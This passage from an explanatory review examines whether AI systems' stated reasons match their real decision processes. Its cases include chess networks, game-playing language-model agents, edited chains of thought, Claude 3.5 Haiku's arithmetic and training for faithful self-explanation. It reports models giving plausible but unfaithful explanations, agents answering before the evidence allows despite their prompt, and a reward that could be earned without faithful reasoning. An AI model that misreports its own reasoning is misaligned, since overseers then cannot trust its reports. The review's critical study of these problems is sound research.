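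Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's look-ahead tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The probe could still predict the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy. The network had found the winning plan, which raised the probability of the winning move, but not enough for the network to choose it.

Researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the network's plan in the last layers. They tested this by shifting its internal activations in a direction that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had solved in earlier layers but got wrong in its final output. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same shift solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

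This supports their explanation, but the 71.7% is weaker evidence than it looks. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices and checks, so pushing the network towards aggressive play would help it solve many of them whether or not it had found the plan. The shift also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. The researchers ran these causal tests on only one network.

In the forgotten puzzles, the network foresees a checkmate but plays a quiet move instead. A rationale generator with full access to the look-ahead could truthfully report the checkmate plan, but it would be wrong to give that plan as the reason for the quiet move. A rationale about keeping the king safe would probably be closer to the real reason. So a tester has to show both that the network contains the plan and that changing the plan changes the move the network plays.

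The table lists the methods by how much each one connects the text to the agent.

| Method | What reaches the text from the agent | What this guarantees | What can still be invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogger generator | The state and the move | Nothing about why the agent moved | The whole reason |
| Tool-checked commentary | Nothing about the choice | Most checked claims are true of the board | The player's reason |
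| Concept-guided commentary | Concepts found in Leela's last shared layer, and an engine's evaluation | The network's numbers contain information about the concept, as far as the classifier is accurate | That the concept affected any choice, and whatever the language model adds |
| Aligned attention | The controller's output and the regions it attended to | The strongly aligned generator uses the same regions as the controller; the weakly aligned one tends to | What in the region mattered, and whether it mattered |
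| Evaluation factors | Named factors from the engine's formula | The factor is part of the formula | That the factor decided between two moves, and reasons added by an expert |
| Influence predictors | Estimates learned from the agent's own training | The agent's training included the cited reward | That the reward decided this move, especially far from any reward, and feelings such as fear |
| Tests inside the network | Its internal numbers and the effects of changing them | The tested plan affected the probability of the move in that position | Anything the tester did not test, including whether the plan prevailed |

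## When the player writes its own reasons

In most of the systems described so far, one program plays and another writes the explanations. Given a position as text, a single large language model can choose a move and explain it in English.

Unlike two Frogger agents, two language models that make the same move in the same state can generate different explanations. The difference may reflect how each model chose its move, but nothing in a language model's design guarantees this.

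### Before the move and after it

A language model writes its output a piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything already on the page, so the order of move and explanation matters. If the explanation comes first, the probability of the whole output is

p(text | state) × p(move | state, text)

The text appears in the second factor, so it can change the move. Text of this kind is called a *chain of thought*, and many recent models write a great deal of it before they answer. If the move comes first, the probability is

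p(move | state) × p(text | state, move)

and the text can have no effect on the move. The last factor has the same form as the function that the Frogger generator learned. The difference is that the network writing the text has also just computed the move, and can still draw on the internal numbers it used. It might do so, or it might work out a good reason from the position and the move, as an onlooker would.

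Suppose a language model plays Frogger in state B of the invented table, with cars to the left and directly ahead. It writes that cars block the way, then goes right. A tester can replace that sentence with one claiming that the lane ahead is clear, and let the model continue. If it now goes up, the text influences the move. If it still goes right, the text probably made little difference. A reason written after the move can't be tested this way, so the tester can only run behavioural tests, such as removing the cars, or look inside the network.

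Language models still learn how to explain from people. They train on human writing and are penalized for failing to predict the next word, much as the Frogger generator was. Developers usually add a stage that rewards responses people prefer. Neither stage checks whether an explanation accurately describes the model's own computation.

The order in which a player writes its reasons and its move may not show which came first. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, which connects a small language model to the chess network Leela and lets it consult Leela's internal numbers at every word. The language model writes a prose explanation, then its best move on a separate line. Its estimated rating is 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on the chess site Lichess. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071.

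The prose comes before the official move, so it could in principle determine it. But in the shortened sample in the paper, "The best move is d1Q+" appears near the start of the prose and the reasons come afterwards, too late to affect that first mention of the move. The move could also have come from Leela's network, which plays at a near-superhuman level without using English.

QUEEN's training raises a further doubt about its reasons. In each of seven rounds, the model analysed the positions that would follow its most promising moves and combined the results into one explanation of why the best move was better than the others. It then learned to write the combined explanation directly. The rounds raised its rating from 1782 to 2697. When the finished model writes that a rival move loses a rook, it is imitating explanations that earlier versions wrote after comparing the moves. It may make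 a similar comparison internally, since Leela's network seems to look ahead, but the sentence is not evidence that it does.

Bhaskar and colleagues judge the explanations by accuracy (measured by playing strength), substantiation (measured by chess puzzles) and coherence (graded by language models), but none of these measures faithfulness.

### Answering while several answers remain

A simple way to check a model's stated reasons is to look for moves that don't fit them. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with games where the agent must gather evidence about a hidden answer before committing to one. Its seven training tasks include Minesweeper, a key-finding task from the MiniGrid collection and a puzzle about lifting cups to find an object.

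Before each action, the model writes a *belief line* listing the answers it still considers possible, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The prompt instructs it to answer only once the evidence leaves one possible answer. The simulator implements the rules, so it can calculate exactly which answers the evidence still allows.

Sin and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks, two of which the models never saw in training. Before training, depending on the model and benchmark, the models answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and the belief line still listed several answers.

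The paper's title is a little strong for this result. An agent that writes "cups 2, 4" and then answers cup 4 has guessed and disobeyed the prompt, but its answer doesn't contradict its stated belief. Contradictions were rare. When the line named a single answer and the agent then answered, it gave that answer at least 96% of the time. The belief line was a good guide to which answer the model would give, but a poor guide to when it would stop and answer.

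To change this, Sin and colleagues rewarded each action by comparing it with the choice of an ideal player who had the same evidence. Suppose the agent has lifted two of four cups, and the object must be under cup 2 or cup 4. Lifting cup 2 scores 0. Answering cup 4 scores −7.42, even if the object is there. An ordinary reward for correct answers would have given the lucky guess full credit.

After training, the models answered on only 0.1% to 2.2% of the turns described above. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 points on average, yet the reward did not depend on the belief line. When the researchers rewarded one model for accurate belief lines alone, its accuracy barely changed on the training games (24.6%, against 24.5%) and fell on the other two benchmarks.

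So the actions came to match the words, although the reward did not depend on them. Sin and colleagues conclude that the trained agent acts on its belief. Their main evidence is that the lines and actions match more often, but this could also happen if training made the agent more cautious in general. Changing a line from "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4" and checking whether the agent then answers would distinguish the two explanations.

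Acting in line with a belief also doesn't help if the belief is wrong or the agent never finds the evidence it needs. Training did not improve accuracy on Minesweeper or the MiniGrid task. A step in these games raised the probability of the correct answer by about 1% or less, and the trained agents kept looking instead of answering. They answered in only 3% to 16% of Minesweeper games. When they did answer in either game and their belief line had a single answer, that answer was right 32% of the time.

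Two studies of poker apply similar checks to whole paragraphs of reasoning. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) uses a language model to score, from 0 to 2, how clearly a player's reasoning implies the action it took. A player whose reasoning points to folding, but who then raises, scores 0. *TriEx* (2026) also compares the stated reasons with the odds, such as the player's estimated chance of winning the hand. It calls an explanation rationalized if it contains contradictions or implausible justifications, or leaves out beliefs that mattered to the decision. Rationalized explanations became much more common once shared cards were on the table.

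These checks are good at catching contradictions, but a model that decided to fold and then made up a sensible reason would pass both. A model that misjudged its odds and accurately reported the mistaken estimate might fail the second. *TriEx* therefore measures a mix of poker skill and faithfulness, and its finding could partly mean that the models play worse with more cards to consider.

### Editing the reasoning

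Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* and changed the reasoning itself. Their agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, moves through a 9 by 9 grid where it must pick up a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid as text, writes out its reasoning and outputs one of four directions.

To find out when the decision forms, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose at once. The move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the text, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the text. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly announced a choice, the preference had usually settled about 500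 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the announcement.

Roughly half the reasoning therefore came after the model's preference had stopped changing, so that half is doubtful as an account of how the model decided. But researchers can tell when the preference settled only in hindsight, and the later text may have kept the preference in place or raised its probability. The first half is harder to dismiss, because the preference was still changing while the model wrote it.

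The editing experiments show that the text affects the move. In one, Okcu and colleagues attached reasoning from one situation to the prompt for another, where the model had made a different move. The model then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made. The first tenth of the borrowed text was enough to cause this shift, probably because it described the wrong position and the model relied on that description instead of the grid.

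In another experiment, they added a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model always switched when the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7, and it still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of all cases.

These edits don't establish that the stated reasons are the real ones, though, because the added sentence gave no reason, only a recommendation. A closer test would change one stated reason, for example from "the cell above is a wall" to "the cell above is open", and leave the recommendation to the model.

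The gap in the paper's title is a slightly different one, between the model's answers about the grid and its moves. Okcu and colleagues asked the model separate questions about the grid, such as whether the cell on the left was a wall. In three cases that they present as illustrations, it correctly reported a wall in the direction of its move and walked into it anyway. Three cases show only that this can happen. Because the questions were separate, the answers also don't reveal what the model had written before it moved.

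The researchers also measured the gap over all 3,194 decisions, as the value lost by making the chosen move instead of the one that best suited the agent's apparent beliefs and preferences. Reasoning reduced it from 0.467 to 0.268. A reduction is plausible, but the numbers are rough because they depend on a model of the agent's preferences. With four moves to choose from, that model predicted the agent's moves in unfamiliar states only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after it.

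### Guessing the move from the explanation

If a chess explanation contains the considerations behind a move, a reader with the position should be able to work out the move even after every mention of it is blanked out. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, used this test on 200 endgame puzzles, with language models writing and reading the explanations.

When GPT-4.1-mini read its own explanations with the moves blanked out, it recovered 38% to 40% of the moves, but it may simply have chosen the same move again from the position. Two other models recovered only 6% to 10%. Parfenova gave these two models different information on a subset of 50 puzzles. The table shows how often they named the move the explanation was about.

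| Reader | Position only | Position and blanked explanation | Position and full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.7% | 7.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.7% | 2.0% | 73.7% |

The blanked explanations added 1 to 3 points, which could be chance. Almost all the useful information in the full explanations was the name of the move. But the models reading them were poor at chess, and often failed to produce a readable move when given only the position. A strong player might recognise a move from a remark about cutting off the enemy king when these models could not, so the explanations may contain more useful information than the test detected.

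Even a perfect score would not have proved the explanations faithful, because a reason made up after the move would identify that move just as well, and perhaps better. Parfenova therefore calls the test a behavioural proxy for faithfulness, not direct evidence about the computation.

The study also shows how chess vocabulary can make an explanation look better than the move it explains. In rook endings, explanations that mentioned a typical theme for such endings were easier to match to the model's move than the others (52% against 40%), but the moves they explained were correct less often (9% against 14%). The difference in correctness is small and may be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the right vocabulary comes with the right move.

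Explanations could also do harm. Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rank all the legal moves in each of 50 positions. The correct move was in its top three 42% of the time, but only 26% of the time when a short explanation from a different puzzle was added. As in the grid, text about another situation influenced the model.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Language models can misdescribe their own computation. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimates the size of the sum, another works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

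The explanation is correct arithmetic and convincing, but it doesn't describe the steps the researchers found. It resembles a Frogger rationale because the model's training text is full of people carrying the 1, and people don't describe adding by rough size and last digit. A behavioural test would have trouble exposing the mistake because both methods give the same sums, so changing the numbers would change the answer as the explanation predicts. Lindsey and colleagues could tell the two methods apart because they examined the network's internal steps.

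The order matters here too, because the model gave its answer before its explanation. If it had written out the carrying first, the answer could have depended on those written steps, and the explanation might have been largely faithful.

For some readers, a textbook explanation is more useful than a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) imagine a student asking a language model for the value of 5!. The model may simply have memorised the answer, but the student learns more from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The same is largely true for a beginner reading QUEEN's explanations to improve her chess, but not for someone trying to find out why QUEEN blundered.

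### Training a model to give its real reasons

If explanations don't become faithful by themselves, developers could try rewarding faithfulness directly, which would require a way to measure it during training. Two attempts from 2026, neither involving games, used different measures and got different results.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, changed one detail of a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. One example asks whether Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report "to be helpful" or "to take credit". If inserting the word "secretly" changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention that word, and if the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out. The model received a reward of 1 when its explanation met this standard and 0 otherwise. The model wrote the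 explanation after the decision, so this trained it to report on a choice it had already made.

They scored the results by the correlation between influence and mention, which was close to zero before training. With inserted words, training raised it to 0.536 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. Half of the test questions were influential, so if both kinds of error were equally common, these scores correspond to being right about 77% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

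Cheah and colleagues also tried biased hints, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A. They report correlations of 0.664 and 0.607 for these hints, but they give the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair is probably a mistake.

That other method taught the models to predict, yes or no, whether an inserted word had changed their answer. They learned this about as well, but their explanations still did not mention the word. A model can evidently detect an influence on its answer without mentioning it in its explanation.

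The improvement has limits, most of which Cheah and colleagues acknowledge. They identified the influential words from the model's answers before training, so the trained model may partly be reporting what used to influence it. The explanations became shorter, and nobody measured how convincing they were. Training on inserted words helped little with biased hints (a correlation of 0.178 for Llama, and no comparable effect for Qwen), which suggests the models mainly learned to report the kind of influence they were trained on.

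The method would suit games well, because a simulator can run the same kind of test by adding or removing a car.

The second attempt produced no improvement. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The model wrote its reasoning before each decision. A correct decision earned a reward of 1, or 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. They intended the bonus to make decisions depend on the reasoning.

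The bonus had no measurable effect. Decision quality, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.536 without training, 0.520 with a reward for correct decisions only, and 0.549 with the bonus. These differences are smaller than those between repeated runs of the same training. The dependence that the bonus rewarded did not increase either.

Mendi and Bent's explanation is that the bonus measured the wrong thing. Without any reasoning, the untrained model tended to speak at almost every point. Cutting the reasoning short moved it back towards that tendency, regardless of what the text said. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions. The model could therefore earn the bonus if its decisions depended on some text being there, even if they didn't depend on the reasons in it. The test lacked a control, like a Frogger test that removes the cited cars without also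 testing the removal of uncited ones.

The reasoning did affect the model's decision in this task, however. Before the model reasoned, the researchers could predict its decision from its internal numbers only slightly better than from the conversation alone, but afterwards they could predict it almost perfectly. Compared with filler text, the content of the reasoning had a modest effect on the decision, and the researchers' bonus did not increase that effect.

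The two results are compatible because the studies rewarded different things. Cheah and colleagues rewarded reports about a cause they had inserted themselves, so they could check each report against a known fact. Mendi and Bent rewarded dependence on a whole passage, and had no such fact for each reason in it. After training with their bonus, explanations gave the official reason for speaking 47% of the time, up from 38%. This increase does not establish that the explanations became more faithful, because it measures agreement with an answer key, and reasons can become more correct without describing the model more accurately.

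### Does language-model training favour plausibility?

Agarwal and colleagues argue that it does. Models learn from human writing, which makes their explanations humanlike and so "plausible by default". Training on human feedback rewards whatever seems coherent to the people rating it. Agarwal and colleagues consider this equivalent to optimizing for plausibility and suggest it could work against faithfulness. Their argument resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to systems trained on human explanations, but it concerns models that explain themselves.

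Their paper does not test the argument experimentally, but the later evidence supports its first half. Explanations from Cheah and colleagues' untrained models read like ordinary reasons but were almost unrelated to the inserted words that changed the answers. The addition example also fits, since the model reproduced the explanation that people give.

The claim about human feedback has less support. None of the experiments described here compared the same model before and after training on human feedback. In the closest comparison, Yeo and colleagues found that models with extra training to follow instructions tended to score higher on both plausibility and faithfulness. Cheah and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which training on human feedback improved faithfulness in some settings. Even if rewarding explanations that people like doesn't make them faithful, it may not make them less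 faithful.

The grid experiments complicate the argument in another way. Because the model reads its own chain of thought before acting, imitating human reasoning there can be part of how it decides on a move. The argument is strongest for reasons written after the move, since they have no effect on the choice and ordinary training does not penalize the model for explaining it falsely.

Agarwal and colleagues also point out that most evaluations of models' explanations test plausibility. An explanation of a strong move could get full marks on QUEEN's three criteria, published two years later, even if the model chose the move for some other reason.
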